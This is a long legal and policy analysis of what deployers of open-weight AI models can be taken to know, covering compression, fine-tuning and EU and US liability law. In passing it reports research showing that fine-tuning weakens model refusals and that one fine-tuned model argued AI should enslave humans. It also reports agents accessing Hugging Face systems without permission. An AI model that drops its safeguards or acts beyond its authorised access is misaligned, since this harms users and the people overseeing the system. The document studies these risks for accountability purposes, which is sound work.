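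A deployer may not know that its model is compressed. The homework firm rents from a host, which could store the weights at lower precision to save money. In 2025 Moonshot AI began publishing comparisons of how different hosts ran its Kimi K2 model, after it noticed large differences in how reliably the model used software tools. The firm should ask its host what precision it uses and whether it will announce changes. Asking takes little effort, and the firm can consider a refusal to answer when judging the host.

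### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning adjusts some of the same weights that the model's refusals depend on, so a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests while it learns something unrelated. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

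The effect has appeared in specialist models too. Cisco's *The State of AI Security* (2025) describes a comparison of Llama 2 with three versions that other researchers had adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. None of the three was meant to be less safe, but they were more than three times as likely to follow instructions designed to defeat their safeguards, and more than 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. Cisco sells AI security products, and the 22-fold increase could be small in absolute terms if the original rate was tiny.

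Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. Most modifiers would never choose such data on purpose, but the result should concern anyone who fine-tunes a model on a large amount of old company code without checking it.

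These studies show that harmless data can weaken refusals, but they can't supply a failure rate for the homework model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models repeatedly for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) and found that even trivial changes to the procedure produced surprisingly different safety results. Two modifiers could use the same school exercises and end up with models that refuse quite different shares of harmful requests. Somebody has to test the particular model to learn how much its refusals have weakened.

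### Derivatives without a family tree

The homework firm's host links to the original model, so the firm can at least find the original card. Other deployers have less information. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to offspring and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's licence. There seems to be no reliable count of cards that omit the parent altogether. Such a count would be hard to produce because researchers would need the missing information to identify those cards.

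A deployer who knows how a parent model behaves can't assume that a derivative kept its faults or its virtues. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had served as the base for roughly 2,800 derivatives, including a Brazilian legal research platform. It says that Chinese models carry content controls into such applications, often without developers noticing. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a derivative that lost such a control. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while a model that others had created from it said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

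If the model card doesn't list a parent model, a deployer that searches for the model's name won't find reports about the parent. A court should not presume that the deployer knew what those reports contained unless it had some other clue that the models were connected. But a missing origin is a reason to check. A careful deployer would ask whoever modified or hosts the model where it came from, and if it suspects a particular parent, it can compare the two models. If nobody will answer, it can choose another model. A deployer that gives children a model of unknown origin can fairly be blamed for that choice, even if it can't be blamed for missing a particular report.

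### What the published result is still worth

Published results for the original model are still evidence about a modified copy, because most modifications leave most behaviour unchanged. But a small chance that a modification makes the model much worse can matter more than the likely outcome.

Suppose good published tests put the hospital's omission rate at one in 10,000, the rate at which the expected loss was $25,000 a year and the hospital could skip the nurse's $40,000 check. The hospital then compresses the model. Say there is a 90% chance that compression did no harm and a 10% chance that it raised the omission rate to one in 500, at which the loss would be $500,000 a year. The expected loss becomes

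0.9 × $25,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $72,500

The nurse's check is now worth its cost, although nobody has published anything new or seen the model fail. The hospital could avoid the check by testing the compressed copy. It would need about 1,500 old intake forms to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission at the higher rate.

Nobody else is likely to run that test. The developer doesn't know that the hospital compressed the model, and outside testers have no access to the hospital's copy. If a modifier publishes its version, other people can test it, but the modifier still has a large advantage because it has both versions, knows what it changed, and can compare them before anyone relies on the modified one. A deployer that modifies its own model therefore can't defend itself by saying that no report described the problem.

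The model is also only one part of what the deployer runs. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives an invented example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. The system retrieves his messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies him as in crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. He ends up with a formal report on file over a moment of stress. Testing the open-weight model alone would not have revealed this problem, because the model roughly followed the other components' instructions.

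Neumann and Singh point out that each party usually sees only the parts it manages, and that open weights don't solve this, since the software around them may still be closed. The deployer is often the first party able to test the parts together, so it is reasonable to expect it to test the whole system. But this doesn't justify presuming that the deployer knows how a host altered the model when it couldn't see the changes.

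### Should innocent fine-tuning bring a duty to retest?

The modifier of the homework model meant only to make it better at school exercises. The argument for making the modifier test it again is mostly about cost. If its refusals had weakened as much as Llama 2's did, so that the model complied with 16.1% of harmful requests, then trying 20 such requests would reveal the problem with a probability of

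1 − 0.839²⁰ ≈ 97%

Research has linked fine-tuning on harmless data to weaker refusals since 2023. Under Choi's standard of the reasonably prudent modeler, someone who publishes a fine-tuned model in late 2026 should therefore know about the risk. Asbestos makers had to test their own product in proportion to the danger, and it is hard to see why someone who changes a model and offers it to strangers should not have to test it.

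The argument against requiring modifiers to test their models is that many are unpaid and release dozens of experiments that nobody uses. They can't rerun the developer's unpublished tests, and a full safety evaluation costs more than most fine-tuning. A strict duty might lead them to publish fewer models, or to publish more under pseudonyms. A test of twenty requests would also miss rare failures, and a modifier might advertise the result as proof of safety.

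A limited duty would address most of this. A modifier that publishes a model should compare it with the original on a small set of harmful requests and on the use it recommends. If it doesn't, it should disclose that it fine-tuned and compressed the model and has not tested its refusals. This disclosure takes little effort and puts every deployer on inquiry notice. More testing is reasonable where the modifier promotes a risky use, such as tutoring children or summarising symptoms. The modifier should repeat the comparison for each new version because of the variation Fraser and colleagues found.

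A deployer that fine-tunes a model for its own service has less excuse than a hobbyist for not knowing the model's hazards. It knows who will use the model and earns something from the change, and its users have no one else to protect them.

### Hacker and Holweg's test for a substantial modification

Changing a model enough can make the modifier as responsible for it as if they had built it. *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes a test for when this should happen under European law. The test combines a threshold for how much computation the modification used with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the change introduced or amplified a risk. A modifier who met the test would become a new provider under the EU's AI Act and a new manufacturer under its revised product liability rules. Hacker and Holweg want the two to match so that a modifier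 who is responsible under one law is also responsible under the other.

Compute is easy to measure and gives modifiers a clear answer, but it measures effort better than danger. Suppose the homework model has 8 billion parameters, the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the modifier fine-tuned it on 20 million. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

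| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 20 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tuning used a little over one millionth of the compute used to train the original model. Any compute threshold that exempts ordinary fine-tuning would also exempt this model, whether or not it still refuses harmful requests.

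The decision therefore has to rest on the review of consequences. The modifier chose school exercises, so it should have expected children to use the model, and a loss of refusals matters more with children. But the modifier can't tell whether it amplified that risk without comparing the two versions, so in practice the review brings back the duty to retest. The review is less predictable than a numerical threshold, because two honest reviewers could disagree about how much extra risk is substantial. That drawback seems acceptable because the review can catch small changes with large effects.

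The firm did not fine-tune or compress the model, so under the test the modifier would be the new manufacturer and the firm would remain a deployer. This accurately describes who did what, but it gives little help to an injured child's family, who would have to find a person known only by a pseudonym.

### The options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to modification risks in Britain and the EU.

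| Approach | What it could require | Effect on the homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Tests for new dangerous capabilities, and reports of risks and incidents | The firm might get a test result, but only if the rules cover small modifiers and the regulator can find this one. |
| Regulate the original developer | Safeguards against harmful modifications, and limits on some changes | The firm might get a sturdier model without doing anything, though the developer can't foresee every change. |
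| Clarify tort law and issue guidance | No new regulatory duties | The modifier would learn what to test and the firm what to ask. Either could ignore the guidance. |

They recommend voluntary guidance for developers and modifiers. Where governments regulate modification risks, they also recommend some duties on developers to reduce those risks. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Their main concern is severe harm such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a small tutoring model would probably fall outside those duties. Its risks would be left to tort law and to voluntary guidance that a three-person firm may not read.

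Williams and colleagues count "scaffolding", the software built around a model, as a form of modification, but they leave out companies that use a model as it is. The firm is near the boundary between the two. It looks like an ordinary deployer if it only writes standing instructions. But if it adds a memory of each pupil's past conversations and a tool for messaging classmates, it has created risks that the modifier had no chance to test, and it should test those itself.

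A court should not presume that the firm knew how often the chatbot would write abuse, since nobody had measured it. But the firm should have known that the original model's refusal results might no longer hold, and it could have tried 20 requests of the kind a spiteful pupil might make.

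## What statutes and bills expect deployers to know

Judges made nearly all the rules described so far, in cases that followed accidents. A legislature can instead require developers to give deployers particular facts before anyone is hurt, and a deployer that has received them can hardly claim not to have known. The European Union already has some rules of this kind. In the United States, the proposals that deal most directly with deployers are still bills, and under one of them a hospital could be held responsible for what a foreign developer knew.

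### What the AI Act makes developers tell other companies

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the developer of a model is its "provider", a company that builds the model into an AI system is a "downstream provider", and a "deployer" uses a system in its professional work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that one organisation can hold several of these roles. The hospital, for example, downloaded bare weights and built an intake system around them, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer of that system. The same is probably true of the bank and the homework firm. A clinic that bought a finished intake product would only be a deployer.

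Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act benefits only downstream providers, the companies that intend to build a general-purpose model into their systems. The model's developer must write documentation for them and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act.

The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, size, architecture, input and output formats and licence, and some information about the training data. They do not include failure rates. The developer's evaluation results go into a separate file under Article 53(1)(a), which only regulators can request. A developer could therefore supply every item in Annex XII without disclosing that its model drops one symptom in 1,000. The hospital's best reply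 would be that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without that figure.

The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, puts all this in one document. It marks each entry as meant for the AI Office (the EU body that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream providers. Companies that sign the code also promise to answer a downstream provider's reasonable questions about capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This makes it much easier to investigate a model. The hospital could email a signatory to ask about omissions in long interviews, and if it didn't, a court might ask why. The promise binds only signatories, though, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign.

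These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, 2025). Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53(2) exempts developers of many open-weight models from the duty to document them. A developer qualifies if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The public then has much of what Annex XII requires, but usage information can be much less detailed than an account of the model's limitations.

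The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10²³. The original model behind the homework chatbot was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is between the two limits, so its developer doesn't have to give the homework firm any documentation if the licence qualifies as free. A larger open-weight model may come with better documents because its developer can't use the exemption.

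Developers who make money from a model can also lose the exemption. PPC Land reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, charging for commercial use disqualifies a model. Mistral Medium 3.5, whose licence has special terms for companies with large revenue, may therefore fall outside the exemption. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as making money, unless the developer does it only for security.

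That last rule is awkward for a developer that wants to keep a list of downloaders to warn them about hazards later. The developer can argue that safety warnings serve a security purpose, but using the list only for those warnings would be safer.

### High-risk uses and the hospital

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists several kinds, including systems for emergency patient triage, so the hospital's intake system may well qualify. The hospital could argue that the system only does preparatory work for a nurse, which the Act sometimes exempts. Neither the bank's coding agent nor a homework chatbot sold to families appears to be on the list.

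Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed endangers people, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. This standard is close to the American idea of reason to know. Six summaries that omit chest pain would probably be enough to trigger the duty, but Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to look for outside evaluations.

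Article 26 would add little to the hospital's knowledge, because the instructions come from the system's provider, which here is the hospital itself. Its duties as a provider are more demanding, because Article 9 requires it to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health and safety, so it must look for them.

A deployer also becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, specified that the first provider must then give the new one technical documentation and access for testing, and inform it about "known limitations and failure modes".

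The hospital most needs information about failure modes, but it may not get it. The first provider can avoid the duty to provide it by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty also covers AI systems, and a developer that publishes only weights has arguably released a model rather than a system.

Article 25(4) covers models. Whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a written agreement between the hospital and a developer that has never heard of the hospital. Standard terms on the download page might satisfy this requirement, but terms written for everybody seem unlikely to specify what one hospital needs.

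None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which could include a medical device. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

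Article 4 already requires all three deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Omnibus changes to this article as small, but under one of them employers no longer have to ensure any specific level of knowledge. The article might help show that a hospital should have taught its nurses that chatbots omit things, but it can't show that the hospital should have known the omission rate of one model.

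### Europe's new product liability rules

The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but doesn't specify whom an injured patient can sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, however, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, while the person who gave it away is not. Suppose the homework firm sells its chatbot in Germany, and the modifier is a hobbyist who never earned anything from the model. If the chatbot's tendency to write abuse is a defect and the bullied classmate suffers a medically recognised psychological injury, the firm may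 have to pay for a flaw the hobbyist introduced.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will similarly be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. The bank's account holders would therefore get little from the Directive. The hospital faces a greater risk of liability, because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

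Ignorance of a defect excuses a manufacturer only if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the manufacturer itself had read. In a 1997 case on the previous directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought that a European manufacturer could not be expected to find, for example, research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Today it would be much harder to argue that a report in Chinese on a Chinese model's hazards was inaccessible, since anyone can find it online and translate it in seconds.

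The defence would rarely help with the hazards in these examples. A short test would very probably have exposed the homework model's weakened refusals, and existing methods could find even the hospital's rarer omissions, though at some expense. The defence suits a danger that no known test could reveal, such as a new kind of hidden sabotage.

The relevant period also includes any time the product is still under the manufacturer's control. The homework firm runs its chatbot as a service and can change it at any time, so it can't rely on what people knew at launch.

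### Who has adopted the Directive

Member states must bring the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The original text applied it to products marketed after that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so products marketed on the 9th are included. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the states' progress in late summer:

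| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Twelve, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along |
| First steps only | Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria |
| No known movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the older national law for a while. The knowledge defence will also vary by state. The homework firm could raise it in Germany, which keeps it except for genetically engineered products, but not in Finland, which doesn't allow it. Hungary limits the defence for medicines.

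The Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a company that only uses a defective product is still subject to national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that MEPs disagree about whether to bring back separate rules.

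### The AI LEAD Act

The main American bill is the Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would let injured people sue the developer of an AI system in federal court for careless design, missing warnings, broken promises or a dangerous defect. For missing warnings, Section 101(c)(3) requires the claimant to prove that when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

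For open weights, that moment is the day of publication. GLM-5.3 was published about two months before Irregular's report, so the report could not show what Z.AI should have foreseen, but it could help show that the tendency was discoverable in August. Unlike the Third Restatement, the section imposes no duty to warn people later.

The bill's standard for a warning is what an ordinary user would know, and a developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious. Risks are presumed not to be obvious to anyone under 18, including the users of a chatbot for 11- to 16-year-olds.

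Under Section 102, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to its intended use. Failing to read a public report would not by itself make a deployer liable under this section. State negligence law would still apply, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

A deployer would still have a reason to read the model card. Under the bill, a use that the developer intended can't count as misuse, and if the developer names no intended use, a court infers one from the target market and the manner of distribution. If the developer publishes the weights for everyone and states no purpose, almost any use is arguably intended. But if the card rules out medical use, the hospital may be misusing the model. The hospital could argue that it never saw the restriction and so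 did not misuse the model intentionally. The bill doesn't define "intentionally", so a court would have to decide whether the hospital must have known about the restriction or only meant to use the model as it did.

### Standing in for a foreign developer

Section 302 matters most to deployers of foreign models. If the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. In their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley describe the deployer as standing in for the developer.

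Suppose two equally careful hospitals use models to summarize patient interviews, and nurses check the summaries of long interviews. Each hospital's model omits chest pain from the summary of a short interview, and each patient suffers a $500,000 injury. A solvent American company made the first hospital's model, while the second hospital downloaded its model from a foreign developer with no American office or assets.

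The first patient sues both the developer and the hospital. If the hospital hasn't modified or misused the model, the court must dismiss the hospital from the federal claim at its request. The second patient can sue only the hospital, and if she proves that the model was defective, the hospital may owe her the whole $500,000.

The second hospital's knowledge would be irrelevant to a failure-to-warn claim, because section 101(c)(3) concerns the developer's knowledge. If the foreign developer had measured the omission rate and never published it, the result would count against the hospital even though the hospital had no way of seeing it. The patient might struggle to obtain the result from a company abroad, but she wouldn't need it, because she could argue that the developer should have foreseen the omissions. She could also claim for a dangerous defect, where liability is strict and doesn't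 depend on what anyone knew.

The hospital may then seek repayment from the developer, but that right is of little use against a company no American court can reach. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had no agreement with a Chinese developer, so they had no contractual promise to cover such losses either.

Plaintiffs might be able to sue a Chinese developer in an American court. The court would look at the developer's dealings with the United States, and a company that sells online access to American customers is easier to sue than one that only posts weights. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General would publish a register of these agents. A deployer could check the register before choosing a model. But having an agent doesn't guarantee that the developer can pay, and an injunction against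 an unregistered developer would not recall weights already downloaded.

Section 302 could apply to American models too. The person who modified the homework model is pseudonymous and probably can't be held liable, so if the bill treats that person as a developer, the three-person firm may be liable instead. The bill's definition of a deployer includes people who use a system for themselves and makes no exception for small organisations, so it would cover the retired teacher with her free advice service.

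The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A company that chose a foreign model in 2025 could therefore face a legal risk that didn't exist when it made the choice.

### What senators proposed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Hawley announced a different bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both groups. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described the bill as upcoming. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had since introduced it.

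The immediate cause was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Recklessness usually means disregarding a serious risk that one knows about or that is obvious. A bank that had never heard of Irregular's report would be careless at most. A bank whose security team had read the report and still gave the agent unrestricted access to outside systems would be more likely to be found reckless. This standard is therefore less demanding than "should have known", and it gives deployers some reason not to read reports. The bill also concerns hacking, so it would not help the bank's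 own account holders if the agent deleted a payments table.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft bill for state legislatures to copy. Under the draft, a model may be defective if its developer, or anyone else in the value chain, "knew or should have known" of a risk and didn't adequately warn those further down. This could cover whoever modified the homework model, the host that rents it out and the firm that sells the chatbot.

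The draft makes every defendant who helped cause the harm jointly and severally liable, which normally means the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. The court then divides the damages among the defendants, and one factor it considers is each one's "access to information about the model's behavior and risks".

Suppose a court finds the hospital and a developer liable for a $500,000 injury. If the developer had measured the omissions and kept the result private, the court might assign it 90% of the loss, or $450,000. If the developer had published the rate on its model card, the hospital would have had access to the same fact, and the court might split the loss more evenly. With an even split, the developer would pay $250,000, which is $200,000 less. Because the draft refers to access, the hospital could not reduce its share by not reading the card.

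If the developer is abroad, this division may not help the hospital, which could pay the full $500,000 and fail to recover the developer's share, much as under section 302. But the draft limits each party's liability "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and a hospital would argue that it therefore owes only its own share.

The draft also helps claimants prove what a developer knew. Developers must keep their test results, red-team results and incident reports for at least six years, and if they fail to produce them, the court may infer that the records would have counted against them. The draft's definition of a frontier model is broad, covering a model with abilities in two or more areas that could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if it operated without meaningful human control. Lawyers could dispute whether that includes a small homework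 chatbot.

### When a modifier counts as the maker

Each of these laws and bills needs a threshold for how much someone can change a model before they take on the maker's duties. The result for the homework model differs from one to another.

| Law or bill | Changes that count | The homework modifier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Under Commission guidelines, a change that uses more than a third of the original training compute | No |
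| AI Act, high-risk systems | A change the first provider's assessment did not foresee, which affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Probably not, since homework help for families does not appear to be high-risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Where safety rules set no threshold, an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that also adds to or alters the hazard | Possibly, if its refusals weakened and the modifier acts commercially |
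| AI LEAD Act | A deliberate change the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, which alters the product's purpose, use, function or design | Probably not, if the licence allows fine-tuning |
| Future of Life Institute draft | A material change the developer could not reasonably foresee, which causes the harm | Probably not, because routine fine-tuning is excluded |

The compute test is the clearest, and the homework modifier, who used about a millionth of the original compute, falls far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below it, and that a modifier above it has to document only its own changes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the test is hard to apply when nobody knows the original compute figure. Hacker and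 Holweg propose an additional review of consequences, which would catch a small change that removed a model's refusals.

The two American texts make it harder to hold modifiers responsible when a model is open. Developers expect people to fine-tune open-weight models, and most licences allow it, so the change is authorised and foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's draft is meant to leave responsibility with the original developer in that case. The AI LEAD Act is less clear, because it lists fine-tuning as part of a product's design, and anyone who "designs" a product is a developer. A court could therefore treat the modifier as a developer even if the modification wasn't substantial.

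### Three state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to specifying what deployers should know. It covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers to document known limitations for deployers, and deployers to take reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care. Developers must still give deployers documentation, and deployers must tell people when they use automated systems in such decisions.

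California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved.

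A bank that runs one of these models could learn something about the model's hacking ability from the summaries. The hospital would learn almost nothing about omissions, because the law defines a catastrophe as an event such as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model that the homework model was adapted from is more than 100 times too small for the law to cover.

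New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The incident reports would be useful to deployers, but they go to officials, so a deployer should be presumed to know only what the state or the developer later makes public about the incidents.

### Who must disclose, and what follows for deployers

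Few of these texts contain an express presumption about what a deployer knows, so most entries in the last column are inferences about how a court would probably treat the disclosure.

| Law or bill | Who must disclose | To whom | What the deployer is then taken to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Developers of general-purpose models, unless the open-source exemption applies | Companies building the model into a system | The contents of the documentation, and perhaps the answers to obvious questions it could have asked |
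| AI Act, Article 53(2) | Exempt open-source developers, who must publish weights, architecture and usage information | The public | How the developer says to use the model, but not its failure rates |
| AI Act, Article 25 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | First providers of systems that become high-risk, and suppliers of models for high-risk systems | The new or high-risk provider | Known limitations and failure modes, if it receives them |
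| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The provider and the authorities | Dangers that its own monitoring gives it reason to consider |
| Product Liability Directive | Parties to a lawsuit, when a court orders it | The other side | If it counts as a manufacturer, everything discoverable with the most advanced accessible knowledge |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, through warnings | Users | Open and obvious risks. Under section 302, its own knowledge is irrelevant and the developer's counts instead. |
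| Future of Life Institute draft | Everyone in the value chain | Everyone further down | What it should have known, with its share of the loss depending partly on its access to information |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers of systems used in important decisions about people | Deployers | The documented uses and limitations |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public, with incident reports going to the state | Published restrictions on use and, for the biggest companies' models, summaries of catastrophic risk |
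| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the largest models | The public, with incident reports going to the state | The published framework, but not unpublished incidents |

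## Whether warnings passed down the chain reduce harm

Most of these laws and bills, like the duty to warn, rest on the assumption that fewer people will get hurt if deployers learn about a hazard. There is little direct evidence on whether this holds for AI models, but researchers have measured the effects of warnings on consumer products, medicines and chemicals for decades. Some of those warnings worked well, but many changed very little.

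### Five steps from a warning to a safer deployment

A warning about a model reduces harm only if it reaches the deployer, someone reads and understands it, the deployer acts on it, and the action works. Psychologists use similar sequences. In Michael Wogalter's model, reproduced in the research guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, people have to notice a warning, keep paying attention, understand and remember it, believe it and feel motivated before they change what they do.

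Suppose the five steps succeed at the rates below, which are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Harm prevented if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the deployer | 70% | 12.0% |
| Somebody reads it | 50% | 16.8% |
| The reader understands it | 60% | 14.0% |
| The deployer acts on it | 50% | 16.8% |
| The action works | 80% | 10.5% |

The warning then prevents about 8% of the harm:

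0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.084

Improving the weakest steps would help most. The share of harm prevented would double if every deployer who received the warning read it, or if every deployer who understood it acted. Perfect delivery alone would raise the share only to 12%. To prevent half the harm, each of the five steps would need to succeed about 87% of the time.

An 8% reduction can still be worth having. If 100 hospitals used the intake model and each expected to lose $250,000 a year from omitted symptoms, the warning would save about $2.1 million a year, and adding it to the model card costs almost nothing. But if the developer could retrain the model to halve the omissions, hospitals that installed the new version would avoid half their expected losses without having to read about the problem, saving $12.5 million a year if all 100 installed it.

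Multiplying the rates is only correct if each rate is measured among the deployers who completed the previous steps. Otherwise the result can mislead, because deployers who read warnings are probably also the ones who act on them. Suppose half of all deployers are careful and have a 90% chance of reading a warning and a 90% chance of acting on it, while the careless half have a 10% chance of each. The average for each step is still 50%, but 41% of deployers would complete both steps, rather than the 25% that multiplying the averages gives, and the warning would prevent about 14% of the harm. Nearly all of that benefit would go to people whose deployer was already careful.

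Presuming that deployers know what a model card contains mainly encourages them to read it, because not reading it then has worse consequences for them. It may also encourage them to act on what they read, but it doesn't make a badly written card clearer.

### Labels on consumer products

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pooled 243 results from 66 articles. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relationship.

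| Response to the label | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels about using a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

These numbers are correlations, not success rates, so they can't replace the invented ones above. Squaring the correlations for behaviour gives the share of variation that each type of label accounts for, which is about 3% for the first and 15% for the second. People seem more willing to follow advice on using something safely than advice to give it up. If deployers are the same, "have a nurse check long interviews" should work better on a model card than "not for medical use".

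The labels about safe use also affected behaviour more than judgment. This suggests that a warning may change what people do without first changing their minds, perhaps because people often follow a clear instruction without thinking much about the risk. A hospital could therefore benefit from a precise instruction even if nobody there understood why the model drops symptoms.

### Letters to doctors

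When a new danger emerges in a medicine already on sale, European regulators can have its manufacturer write to doctors and pharmacists. Researchers can then check prescription records to see whether prescribing changed.

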